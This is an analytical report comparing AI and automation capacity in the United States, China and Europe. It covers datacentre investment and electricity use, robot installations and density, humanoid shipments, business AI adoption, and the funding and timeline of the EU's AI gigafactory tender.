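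Analysts disagree about whether money or chips limit China more. Logan Wright of Rhodium thinks finance will probably be the bigger limit in the long run, because revenue from the companies' AI laboratories covers less than 8% of this year's spending. Goldman Sachs found that Chinese customers were slow to fill new datacentres in 2026, partly because they couldn't get enough chips. Both can be right, since chips are the more immediate problem. Banks were still willing to lend to ByteDance, which sought $20 billion and secured $29.6 billion.

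### European spending

Europe has no cloud company that invests on the American or Chinese scale, so estimates of its spending usually cover datacentres in Europe, whoever owns them. The consulting firm Oxford Economics calculates that if the EU doubles its datacentre capacity by 2030, investment will reach about €20 billion a year. Quinn's *Is Europe Already Too Far Behind in the AI Race?* also reports the firm's "extreme upside scenario", in which developers finish every early-stage project within five years. Capacity would then triple, and investment would average €45 billion a year.

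Even €45 billion is about 7% of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because some of their spending is in Europe and would count in both figures.

The European Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment over several years through its InvestAI plan, including €20 billion for AI gigafactories. This is the EU's largest published figure, and ECFR notes that it equals about a third of what the four American companies will spend in 2026.

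| Spender or programme | Amount | Period | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four American companies | Over $515bn | January to September 2026 | Spent | Fitzgerald |
| Four American companies | $720–740bn | All of 2026 | Company plans | Fitzgerald |
| Alibaba and Tencent | About $38bn | April to September 2026 | Spent | Company accounts |
| 13 Chinese companies | $139bn | All of 2026 | Rhodium forecast | Stan |
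| Chinese national datacentre network | $295bn | Five years | Official projection | Trivium China |
| Datacentres in the EU | About €20bn a year | To 2030 | Forecast, if capacity doubles | Quinn |
| InvestAI | €200bn | Several years | Target | ECFR |

### Electricity use by region

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the standard estimates of datacentre electricity use, which include datacentres that do no AI work. Datacentres worldwide used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of all electricity consumption. The IEA attributes 45% of datacentre use to the United States, 25% to China and 15% to Europe, and projects a world total of about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives the growth expected in each region.

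| | Use in 2024 (TWh) | Growth to 2030 (TWh) | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Share in 2024 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 187 | 240 | 425 | 45% | 45% |
| China | 104 | 175 | 280 | 25% | 30% |
| Europe | 62 | 45 | 110 | 15% | 11–12% |
| World | 415 | 530 | 945 | 100% | 100% |

In this projection, Europe's datacentres use about 70% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, but their share of the world total falls. China's share rises, though its share of compute would rise less if its chips continued to do less work per watt.

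Worldwide datacentre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, to about 485 terawatt-hours, and use at AI datacentres grew faster. Total use would reach 945 terawatt-hours by 2030 if it grew by about 14% a year, slower than in 2025. In its 2026 update, the IEA still expects total use to double by 2030 and use at AI datacentres to triple.

Announced projects in Europe imply far more growth in datacentre electricity use than the IEA's projection of 70%. *EU's AI Data Center Boom Threatens Climate Targets As Energy Demand Soars* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) examined about 2,900 active and planned datacentres in 32 countries and found that electricity use could rise tenfold if developers built most of the roughly 800 planned sites. The IEA's projection suggests that they will build only a small part of the planned capacity by 2030.

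### From site to power

A datacentre needs land, permits, a grid connection and enough generation to supply it. In some European markets the connection alone can take up to ten years, according to Yu's *The AI race is shifting to power*. The problem is worst in the old datacentre hubs. *EU-Rechenzentren* (2026), an article on a German investor website, reports that grids in Dublin, Amsterdam and Frankfurt are already at their limits. It also cites an industry target of doubling Frankfurt's IT power, from 1,273 megawatts in 2026 to 2,546 in 2031, which would be hard to meet without a stronger grid.

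Speculative projects may make the wait for a grid connection longer. In the United Kingdom, 140 proposed datacentres could need 50 gigawatts, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. That is 5 gigawatts more than the country uses at its peak. Developers will not build all of them, but grid companies can't easily tell which are serious.

American developers face local shortages too, because nearly half of the country's datacentre capacity is in five regional clusters. Some avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating their own power, as SpaceXAI does with gas turbines at Colossus 2. Some European sites also connect directly to gas-fired plants.

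China has more room to expand its datacentres. It already uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than twice as much as the United States, and its consumption has been growing faster. The IEA expects datacentres to need an extra 175 terawatt-hours in China by 2030, less than 2% of the country's current consumption, and an extra 240 terawatt-hours in the United States, nearly 6% of current consumption there. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* reports that datacentres could account for almost half of the growth in American electricity demand.

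### EU rules in late 2026

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 to speed up construction. The act would require every member state to create at least one "acceleration zone" where permits take no more than 12 months. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating it in late November. Faster permits would help only if grid connections also came sooner, since a datacentre can't open without power.

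The Commission is also trying to make datacentres more efficient. In September it proposed a rating scheme for sites with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, with labels from A to G. The first labels are expected from August 15, 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026). A consultation on minimum performance standards runs until December 14, 2026.

A site could earn an A by drawing no more than 1.15 times the power its computing equipment uses. The EU average in 2025 was 1.29. At that ratio, a 129-megawatt grid connection supports 100 megawatts of computing equipment, and at 1.15 it would support about 112. Better efficiency could ease the shortage of grid capacity slightly. Neither proposal was in force, so neither can explain why Europe fell behind.

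### Whether electricity prices explain Europe's lag

Electricity costs more in Europe than in the United States, but it is a small part of the cost of AI. A megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets in 2025. ECFR calculates that using it to power the newest AI chips, rented out at Amazon's list prices, would bring in about $8,540 before the cost of the chips. The electricity would cost only about 1% of that revenue.

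The list price makes the business look more profitable than it is. A gigawatt of computing equipment running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would earn about $75 billion at ECFR's rate. In Epoch AI's cost model, the entire capital cost of a gigawatt is $38 billion. At the list price, a datacentre would recover that cost in about six months and have little trouble raising money, so most large customers presumably pay much less.

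Wu provides a more cautious benchmark. He expects Alibaba's investment in AI computing to pay for itself within three years. For a datacentre that costs $38 billion per gigawatt, this would require the following income after paying for electricity:

$38 billion ÷ (3 years × 8.76 million MWh a year) = about $1,450 per MWh

Adding $95 for the electricity gives revenue of about $1,540. (This ignores staff, cooling and other running costs.)

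| | At Amazon's list prices | With a three-year payback |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue per MWh | $8,540 | $1,540 |
| Revenue ÷ electricity cost | 90 | 16 |
| Electricity's share of revenue at $95 | 1% | 6% |
| Electricity's share of revenue at $190 | 2% | 12% |

Even in the cautious case, a site could pay twice as much for power, an extra cost of about $0.8 billion a year per gigawatt, and still keep most of its income. If the chips were already bought and had to wait a year for a grid connection, the owner would miss out on about $12.7 billion, as much as the extra electricity cost over 15 years. Developers can reduce the loss by ordering chips later, but they still open a year behind their competitors.

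Electricity prices can still decide which European site a developer chooses. Power in Narvik, Norway, costs at least 5 cents per kilowatt-hour less than in the most expensive parts of Europe, which would save a one-gigawatt site more than $400 million a year. That saving is a good reason to choose Norway over Germany if both can offer a grid connection at the same time.

ECFR argues that finance is Europe's main problem. American cloud companies pay for most of their construction from their own earnings, while smaller European developers need loans. Banks are reluctant to lend because there is no public price they can use to estimate what a datacentre will earn in three years, and rents on older chips fall whenever Nvidia releases a new generation. ECFR proposes a European market for compute, though it concedes that this would not speed up permits or grid connections.

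Difficulty raising money helps explain why European companies own so few AI datacentres, but it is a weaker explanation for why Europe has so few. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can raise money more easily than any European developer and already hold most of Europe's cloud market, so they could build much more there. Slow grid connections are one likely reason they don't. Yu also cites OpenAI's decision to step back from a large British datacentre project as a sign that building quickly is difficult.

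Demand probably matters too, but its effect is harder to measure because European customers can use models that run elsewhere. An American company that can get power sooner in another country has little reason to wait for a site near Frankfurt, unless its customers or the law require the computing to stay in Europe.

### Whether the gap will widen

Oxford Economics' *No US-style AI investment boom to drive EU growth* (2026) predicts that the gap between the EU and the United States will widen because the EU has too little capital for risky projects, slow planning, and too little cheap, reliable electricity and cooling. Datacentres also compete with public infrastructure projects for construction workers. Oxford Economics estimates that the United States already has five times the EU's datacentre capacity and that China has twice the EU's. It also finds that EU imports of AI hardware have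 been flat for several years, which agrees with the Federal Reserve study of trade data.

The European Commission has an ambitious goal of tripling the EU's datacentre capacity within five to seven years. Oxford Economics treats tripling in five years as its extreme case. Industry figures for Germany, which rise from 2,167 megawatts in 2026 to 4,228 in 2031, are closer to Oxford Economics' assumption that capacity will double.

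Yu, who runs the energy research group Centre for Net Zero, makes the best case against this pessimism, arguing that Europe has plenty of clean power but coordinates it badly. Electricity consumption in Germany and Britain has fallen by 15% to 30% since 2005, so the grid's fixed costs are spread over fewer sales. New datacentres could add sales and lower prices for everyone. They would also need fewer grid upgrades if developers built them near wind, solar or hydropower, or if they used less power at peak times. Oxford Economics partly agrees, since it sees the Nordic countries and parts of southern Europe as attractive alternatives to the old hubs.

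Yu's argument shows that Europe could build faster, but not that it could catch up. Tripling capacity in five years means growing by about 25% a year, while the four American companies' quarterly spending has risen by more than 80% in a year. If the gap stops widening, the cause is more likely to be slower American spending than faster European building. JPMorgan expects world spending on AI infrastructure to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, but thinks quarterly spending could level off by early 2028.

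## What robot counts and business surveys show about automation

In 2025 China installed 354,000 industrial robots, the EU 60,500 and the United States 38,500, so Europe is ahead of the United States in factory robots even though it comes last of the three in compute. Nearly all published robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body in Frankfurt, which is not a neutral observer. Popa (2026) points out in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, is also a vice-president at Teradyne Robotics.

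### How the IFR counts robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) defines an industrial robot as a machine that works automatically, moves in at least three axes, and can be reprogrammed and adapted for different jobs. A welding arm in a car plant qualifies, but a wheeled cart that carries parts around the plant doesn't. If the cart has a robot arm on top, the IFR counts the arm.

According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), most large suppliers report their robot installations directly to the IFR, broken down by country, industry and task. The IFR uses data from national robotics associations to check these figures and fill gaps. For legal reasons, the Chinese association can report only its own members' sales, so the IFR may miss some robots from small Chinese makers. If so, China's lead is slightly larger than the published figures show.

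Many suppliers report shipments because they don't know when the customer switches a robot on. A robot shipped in December may spend months in the workshop of the company that builds it into a production line. A reseller may also export a robot without telling the maker. These errors matter more for a small country's figure in a single year than for the comparison between China and Europe.

The operational stock is an estimate. Japan's association calculates its own, but for other countries the IFR assumes that every robot works for exactly 12 years:

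Operational stock at the end of 2025 = installations from 2014 to 2025

Müller concedes that the true service life of robots is uncertain. A study in 2000 suggested that it could be closer to 15 years, while some of today's low-cost robots may last less than five. Assuming a longer life would raise the estimated stock most in countries that automated early, such as Germany, while assuming a shorter life for low-cost robots would probably lower China's the most.

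The possible error for China is limited, because most of its robots are new. China had just over 1 million robots in 2021 and 2 million in 2024, according to IFR (2025). Adding the 2025 installations and subtracting the few robots that reached the 12-year limit brings the total to about 2.3 million. Chinese makers had about 30% of their home market in 2020, so perhaps 300,000 of the robots from 2021 or earlier are Chinese-made. Even if factories had scrapped all of these, China would still have about 2 million robots, nearly three times as many as the EU.

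### Installations in 2025

Factories worldwide installed about 603,000 robots in 2025 and had 5.08 million in operation at year-end. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives the 2025 results for the main countries, and ZDNet Korea's *산업용 로봇 설치 10년 새 2배↑* gives IFR's 2024 figures.

| | Installations in 2024 | Installations in 2025 | Change | Share of world in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
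| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| EU | 67,800 | 60,500 | −11% | 10% |
| United States | 34,200 | 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Rest of the world | 145,000 | 150,000 | +3% | 25% |
| World | 542,000 | 603,000 | +11% | 100% |

China installed 5.9 times as many robots as the EU and 9.2 times as many as the United States. It accounted for 59,000 of the 61,000 additional robots worldwide, so the market outside China hardly grew. China's share of installations was 32% in 2016, according to the Berliner Zeitung.

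The EU installed 1.6 times as many robots as the United States in 2025, down from twice as many a year earlier. EU installations fell by 7,300, and two industries accounted for about 6,900 of that decline. Centrum.cz's *V továrnách už pracuje 5 milionů robotů* reports that installations fell by 25% in the car industry, to 14,900, and by 13% in metal and machinery, to 13,000.

Germany installs 41% of the EU's new robots, and its demand depends heavily on the car industry, which took 40% of German installations in 2020 and 23% in 2025. Lauer (2026), in *Nachfrage nach Robotik-Automation in Deutschland sinkt deutlich*, cites weak demand for electric vehicles and political uncertainty, which made companies reluctant to invest. The IFR expects German robot demand to fall again in 2026 and recover from 2027.

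American carmakers installed about 13,500 robots, almost as many as in 2024. Based on preliminary figures, IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* attributes the American recovery to food companies, which installed 30% more robots, and to buyers outside manufacturing.

The EU's operational stock of robots rose to a record 712,000 despite the fall in installations, because the robots installed in 2025 outnumbered those that reached the end of their assumed 12-year service life. That is about 14% of the world's robots, compared with China's 45%. The United States has a little over 400,000, or 8%, judging from its robot density and manufacturing employment.

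### Correcting for the number of workers

China's lead in robot numbers disappears when they are measured per worker, because it has far more factory workers than Europe or the United States. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives China 193 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2025, compared with 240 in the EU and 323 in the United States. Germany has 469, and the world average is 152.

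Many older publications rank China above the United States in density, because the IFR used to count only about a third of China's factory workers. It gave China a density of 470 for 2023. The blogger ameliakmichael, in *China’s Robot Density is Overstated*, worked backwards from that number:

1.76 million robots ÷ 470 × 10,000 = about 37 million workers

This was close to an official Chinese figure for manufacturing employees that left out private and rural companies. A Chinese census for 2023 found 105 million manufacturing employees, plus 18 million self-employed workers. With 105 million employees, the same number of robots gives a density of 167.

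The IFR corrected its figures in April 2026, and its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* puts China at 166 robots per 10,000 workers for 2024. This matches the blogger's figure of 167 partly by coincidence, because the blogger's figure is for 2023, when China had fewer robots. A stock of 2 million robots and a density of 166 imply about 120 million workers, so the IFR now seems to include the self-employed. Without them, China's density in 2025 would be around 220, still below the EU's.

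The same method gives about 30 million manufacturing workers for the EU and 13 million for the United States. Dividing 2025 installations by these workforces shows how quickly each region is automating relative to its size. Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE* compares the density figures for the two years.

| | Robot density, 2024 | Robot density, 2025 | Increase | New robots per 10,000 workers in 2025 |
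|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 307 | 323 | 16 | 30 |
| EU | 231 | 240 | 9 | 20 |
| China | 166 | 193 | 27 | 29 |

Relative to their workforces, China and the United States installed robots at almost the same rate, and the EU installed them a third more slowly. China's robot density rose much faster than the United States' because fewer of its new robots were replacements. The IFR assumes that robots are retired after 12 years, and few Chinese robots are that old, so nearly all the new ones add to the stock. In the United States, almost half of the new robots only replaced old ones, if the 12-year assumption is right and employment held steady.

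If robot density keeps rising by the same amounts each year, China will overtake the EU average in 2028 but remain well behind the United States. Jeff Burnstein, head of the American industry association A3, also expects China to advance quickly, according to *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026).

Small changes in reported robot density are unreliable. The IFR's figure for South Korea, which has the highest density in the world, fell from 1,220 in 2024 to 1,066 in 2025, even though Korean factories installed 30,000 robots that year. The IFR probably revised its data, as it often does when new employment statistics arrive.

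### What Chinese factories buy, and from whom

Three industries installed 72% of China's new robots in 2025. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports 96,400 installations in electronics, 78,900 in car manufacturing and 78,700 in metal and machinery. Chinese carmakers alone installed more robots than all EU industries combined. Their orders rose by 38% while those of European carmakers fell by a quarter.

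Demand in smaller industries is much less steady. Popa reports that robot installations in China's food and drink industry fell by 37% after rising by 86% the year before, and that textile installations fell by 92%. Robots are not yet spreading evenly from electronics and cars to the rest of Chinese manufacturing.

Chinese makers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%, up from about 28% a decade earlier. According to IFR's *China makes AI-powered robots core of national strategy*, their share was still only 30% in 2020 but reached 57% in 2024. That year they supplied 85% of the robots in metal and machinery and 59% of those in electronics.

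Chinese robot makers' share slipped in 2025 because foreign suppliers grew faster, by 27% compared with 15%. Foreign suppliers must have won business within particular industries, since the mix of industries doesn't explain the change. Metal and machinery, where Chinese makers were strongest, grew most. The foreign gains most likely came in car plants, because they need heavy, precise robots and ordered many more of them.

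Heffner attributes China's success to the national robotics strategy, which the government launched ten years ago. The timing only partly supports this. Chinese makers gained almost no market share in the strategy's first five years, then nearly doubled their share in the next four. State support may have needed time to work, but rising labour costs and cheaper Chinese robots could also explain the change.

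The latest version of the strategy is part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which directs AI research towards physical uses and makes robots a main driver of growth. It also calls for technological self-reliance and for modernising older industries. China now has more than 43,000 "intelligent factories", according to the Berliner Zeitung, but this number doesn't show how much of the work in them is automated.

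### Europe as a robot maker

Europe also makes robots, which gives it a stronger position in robotics than in AI chips. The two best-known European makers are ABB, based in Switzerland, and KUKA, based in Germany. But the Chinese appliance company Midea has controlled KUKA since 2017, and Japan's SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy ABB's robotics business. European companies also supply motors, bearings, gears and sensors to robot makers elsewhere, but counts of finished robots don't include these parts.

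Robots, like datacentres, can be counted by location or by ownership, and the results differ. A robot that KUKA builds in Augsburg is German by location and Chinese by ownership. If the IFR treats KUKA as a foreign supplier in China, companies with Chinese owners hold more than 55% of the Chinese market.

B&I's *International Federation of Robotics* reports that German plants made 23,700 industrial robots in 2025, 24% fewer than in 2024, and that exports fell by 37% to 15,100. German factories installed slightly more robots than the country made, whereas in 2024 production exceeded installations by about 4,000. Chinese makers sold about eight times as many robots in China alone as Germany produced.

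Some of the decline comes from robot makers moving production closer to their customers, so a European company can lose output in Germany and gain it in Asia. The export figure also overstates the fall in German-made robots. Foreign brands use Germany as a distribution centre for Europe, and robots that pass through count as exports, so weak European demand lowers the total even when German plants lose no orders. Still, the industry association VDMA warned in February 2026 that Germany was losing market share.

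The United States imports most of its robots, mainly from Japan and Europe, although many American companies build them into complete production systems. Foreign robot makers still invest in Europe. The Japanese company Yaskawa opened its largest European robot plant in Slovenia in June 2026.

### The outlook to 2029

The IFR expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7.5% a year from 2025. The research firm Interact Analysis forecasts similar growth of 6.7% a year through 2030. The IFR's forecast a year earlier, of 575,000 installations for 2025, was about 5% too low, even though the IFR relies partly on the opinions of robot makers and their customers, who might be expected to be too optimistic.

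The IFR predicts that installations in China will grow by 5% to 10% a year as the workforce ages and labour becomes scarcer. That would bring the annual total to between 430,000 and 520,000 in 2029, or 53% to 64% of the world total, compared with 59% now. For China's share to fall, installations elsewhere would have to grow by more than about a third in four years, after barely growing in 2025.

### Humanoid robots

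Chinese companies make almost all of the world's humanoid robots, but few of them do factory work yet. The IFR counted humanoids separately for the first time in 2025 and found that about 7,000 were sold worldwide for industrial and professional use. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that the IFR counts a robot as a humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in places designed for people, even if it has no legs.

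Sales have since grown quickly, though market researchers disagree about the numbers. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports IDC's estimate that companies shipped nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three other counts for the same six months.

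| Source of the count | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | World |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | World |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World |
| A Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers only |

Differences in definition probably explain some of this. AgiBot, the largest maker, sells robots with human-like upper bodies on wheels, which its rival Unitree argues aren't humanoids. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) describes its 7,000 as full-size machines taller than 140 centimetres. That excludes the most-shipped model, Unitree's G1, which is about 130 centimetres tall. But definitions don't explain why Counterpoint credits AgiBot with 9,700 robots and IDC with 8,600.

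Estimates of China's share vary less. According to IDC figures reported in Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış*, Chinese companies made more than 95% of the humanoid robots shipped, and Chinese customers received 78%, or over 19,000. That leaves about 5,500 for the rest of the world, including the United States and Europe. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports a higher share for the makers. Figure AI, the only American company in IDC's top ten, shipped a few dozen robots.

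Most of the robots aren't doing productive work. Counterpoint's breakdown appears in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026):

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Data production and research | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
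| Logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

Manufacturing and logistics together received about 3,900 humanoids in six months. Factories install around 300,000 ordinary industrial robots in the same time. The 3,900 figure may overstate how many humanoids are doing useful work, because many factory projects are trials. Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics, told Reuters that carmakers were testing humanoids in single or double digits per plant.

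The "data production" category covers robots that people operate or train to record movements for AI models. The Chinese government has set up "robot schools" for this purpose, and Webtekno names them as one of the biggest causes of Chinese demand. Shipments may therefore reflect public spending on research as much as a business case for humanoids.

The IFR's statements about how humanoids are used are hard to reconcile. Its press release describes the 7,000 humanoids of 2025 as intended for uses "beyond R&D and entertainment", but Bieller said that many went to research institutions or to companies collecting training data. This may be because the release describes what makers designed the robots for, while Bieller described what buyers did with them. According to the release, most humanoids still perform specialised tasks and often need a remote human operator.

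Forecasts of humanoid shipments differ far more than the counts. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in 2026, while Bank of America expects 90,000. For 2030, IDC forecasts 750,000 and Bank of America 1.2 million. Even to reach IDC's lower figure, shipments would have to almost double every year from Counterpoint's 2026 estimate. Counterpoint also expects industry and services to overtake entertainment and research within five years, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*.

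The IFR is more cautious. Its release on China's robot strategy rules out mass adoption of general-purpose humanoids in factories or homes in the near and medium term, and notes that China's plan expects commercial use only towards 2030. Ordinary industrial robots are faster and more precise at repetitive tasks, so humanoids make sense only for jobs that change often or in places built for people. Price is becoming less of an obstacle, as IDC puts the average humanoid at $29,600, down from $37,000 a year earlier.

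### AI use in business

Europe looks much closer to the United States in business use of AI software than in computing power. The US Census Bureau found that 22% of American firms were using AI in July 2026. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU firms used it in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024.

These percentages measure different things. The Census Bureau surveys employers of every size and asks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Eurostat surveys only firms with at least ten employees. It asks whether they use any of several listed technologies, such as text analysis, image recognition or machine learning, without limiting the question to the previous two weeks.

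Leaving out the smallest firms can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Suppose a country has 80 firms with fewer than ten workers, of which 15% use AI, and 20 larger firms, of which 40% do. Counting every firm gives a rate of 20%, while counting only the larger ones gives 40%. In Eurostat's figures for 2025, AI use also increases with firm size, from 17% of EU firms with 10 to 49 employees to 55% of those with 250 or more.

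Europe's figure would probably be lower if it included the smallest firms, so the American lead may be larger than two percentage points. But the lead may also be smaller, because Eurostat's survey is at least half a year older than the American figure and use in the EU was rising by more than six points a year. The wording of the question also affects the results. When the Census Bureau broadened its question in late 2025, from AI in producing goods and services to AI in any business function, the reported share jumped within weeks.

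China doesn't appear to publish a regular survey of firms comparable to the American and European ones. The best-known official series, from the China Internet Network Information Center, covers individuals. It counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or about 37% of the population. That figure includes personal use, so it can't be compared with the share of firms that use AI in Europe or America. The count of intelligent factories is closer to a measure of business use, but it covers only manufacturing, and a factory can qualify through ordinary automation.

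The surveys make it unlikely that Europe is as far behind the United States in AI use as it is in compute, although they can't show which region's firms use AI most. The United States has more than ten times Europe's compute, but no plausible correction to the survey figures would give American firms ten times Europe's rate of use. The gap in use is probably smaller because European companies can use models that run on American compute.

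This supports part of an argument that the economics columnist Soumaya Keynes made in *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (November 2026). She argues that the AI boom is visible in European data and that the EU is much more than a spectator, though she accepts that Europe has a tiny share of the world's chips and only one of the 64 leading language models. She also dismisses the idea of catching up by spending roughly €800 billion over three years on a frontier model. That would be about €270 billion a year, more than the EU aims to raise in total through its InvestAI plan.

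Europe looks strongest as a user of AI and as a supplier to the companies building it. The share of EU firms using AI rose by almost half in a year, and the makers of the most advanced chips depend on ASML's EUV machines. Europe looks weaker at building AI, since its imports of AI hardware are flat and its datacentre investment is low. Robot installations also fell, mostly because of the slump in the car industry.

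AI use can rise in Europe even while investment there is weak. When a European company pays for a model that runs in the United States, the spending counts as an imported service in Europe and adds to demand for datacentres in the United States.

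## The EU's AI gigafactories as a test of policy

The EU's main plan for getting more computing power is to help private companies build AI gigafactories. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced the programme in February 2025. By early December 2026 the Commission had not chosen any sites, and four fifths of the EU's contribution depended on a budget that politicians had not yet agreed on.

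### From announcement to bids

The gigafactories are a larger version of the EU's 19 "AI factories", which it set up around public supercomputers to serve researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. *Built for Purpose?* (Sieker, 2025), a policy brief for the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, puts each AI factory at up to 25,000 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) points out that one European machine, JUPITER, is among the ten most powerful in the TOP500 list, but that list is a poor guide to AI compute because it ranks scientific supercomputers and leaves out most private AI clusters.

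In April 2025 the Commission proposed five gigafactories of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. According to Sieker, a €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the construction cost, which implies around €12 billion per site. The July 30, 2026 call for bids offers half as much public money, up to €10 billion, for up to seven sites. The Commission hopes to attract at least another €20 billion from private investors, which would bring the total to a little over €4 billion per site.

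Early interest was strong. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). These were only expressions of interest, though. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that no formal bid had arrived by October 22, three weeks before the original deadline. (Bidders for large contracts often file late, so this is weak evidence of a loss of interest.)

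EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, runs the tender and has extended it repeatedly. Bids for medium-sized sites are now due on February 4, 2027. The deadline for large sites moved from November 12 to December 3. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports a further extension to December 30. Virkkunen called the first extension "very regrettable", but said member states had asked for more time to arrange finance and contracts.

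Several groups are preparing bids. The Spanish government has joined with Catalonia's regional government, Telefónica, Banco Santander, the builder ACS and the AI company Multiverse Computing. The French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad belong to the AION consortium, and ServerNews' *Нордическая ИИ-гигафабрика* mentions another, ÆTHER. Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026) describes a plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but has doubts about the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

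The awards are still due in early 2027, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Winners have up to 18 months from signing their contracts to begin operating, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. A consortium that signed in mid-2027 would open its site around the end of 2028. Signing could slip to late 2027 and still fit Virkkunen's hope of starting projects within a year, but the site might then not open until mid-2029. Stan (2026) reported in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* that the Commission had originally aimed for mid-2028.

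### Who pays

The legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which requires other members of EuroHPC, such as the host state, to at least match the EU's contribution. The digital policy group Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the regulation allows public bodies either to help pay for the computing infrastructure or to promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. The tender uses the second method, so private partners must finance the whole site before any public money arrives.

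The EU's purchases can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. An equal contribution from member states brings the public share to 34% of that cost. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* notes that the calculation leaves out buildings, network connections, software, staff and electricity.

Suppose a site costs €5 billion, of which €3.5 billion is for computing infrastructure:

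Maximum EU purchases: 17% × €3.5 billion = €595 million

Equal purchases by member states: €595 million

Public total: €1.19 billion, or 24% of the construction cost

The private partners would have to recover the other €3.8 billion, and most of the running costs, from other customers.

The tender has two lots and two phases. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* gives the required sizes as multiples of Europe's most powerful AI factory. The table is based on the assumption that this factory has about 25,000 chips.

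| | Medium sites (lot 1) | Large sites (lot 2) | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion in total |
| Further EU money per site, phase two | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion in total |
| Chips per site after phase one | About 25,000 | About 50,000 | About 250,000 in total |
| Chips per site after phase two | About 75,000 | About 100,000 | About 600,000 in total |

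Only the €1 billion for phase one comes from the EU's current budget. Member states must at least match it, so about €2 billion of the €10 billion in public money is reasonably certain. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its budget for 2028 to 2034.

National pledges may also be limited to phase one. Portugal, which wants a large site at Sines, has offered up to €200 million for computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). That matches the EU's maximum for phase one but is a fifth of what Portugal would need to match both phases. Companies deciding whether to bid must therefore consider that public bodies might buy only a fifth as much computing time as the Commission has announced.

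### Who gets the computing time

Public bodies will receive a guaranteed share of each site's computing time. Their share will probably be well below 34%, because the price of computing time has to cover electricity, staff and buildings as well as chips. According to a summary by the legislative tracker BILL, the Commission's original proposal gave free access to public-law bodies and to certain small and fast-growing companies.

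Operators can sell the rest to anyone. Open Future found that the tender allows hyperscalers to act as "anchor customers", whose large contracts secure a site's early income. The services these companies run for their own users may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Bidders that rely on a few big customers must show how they will attract more European customers within a set time.

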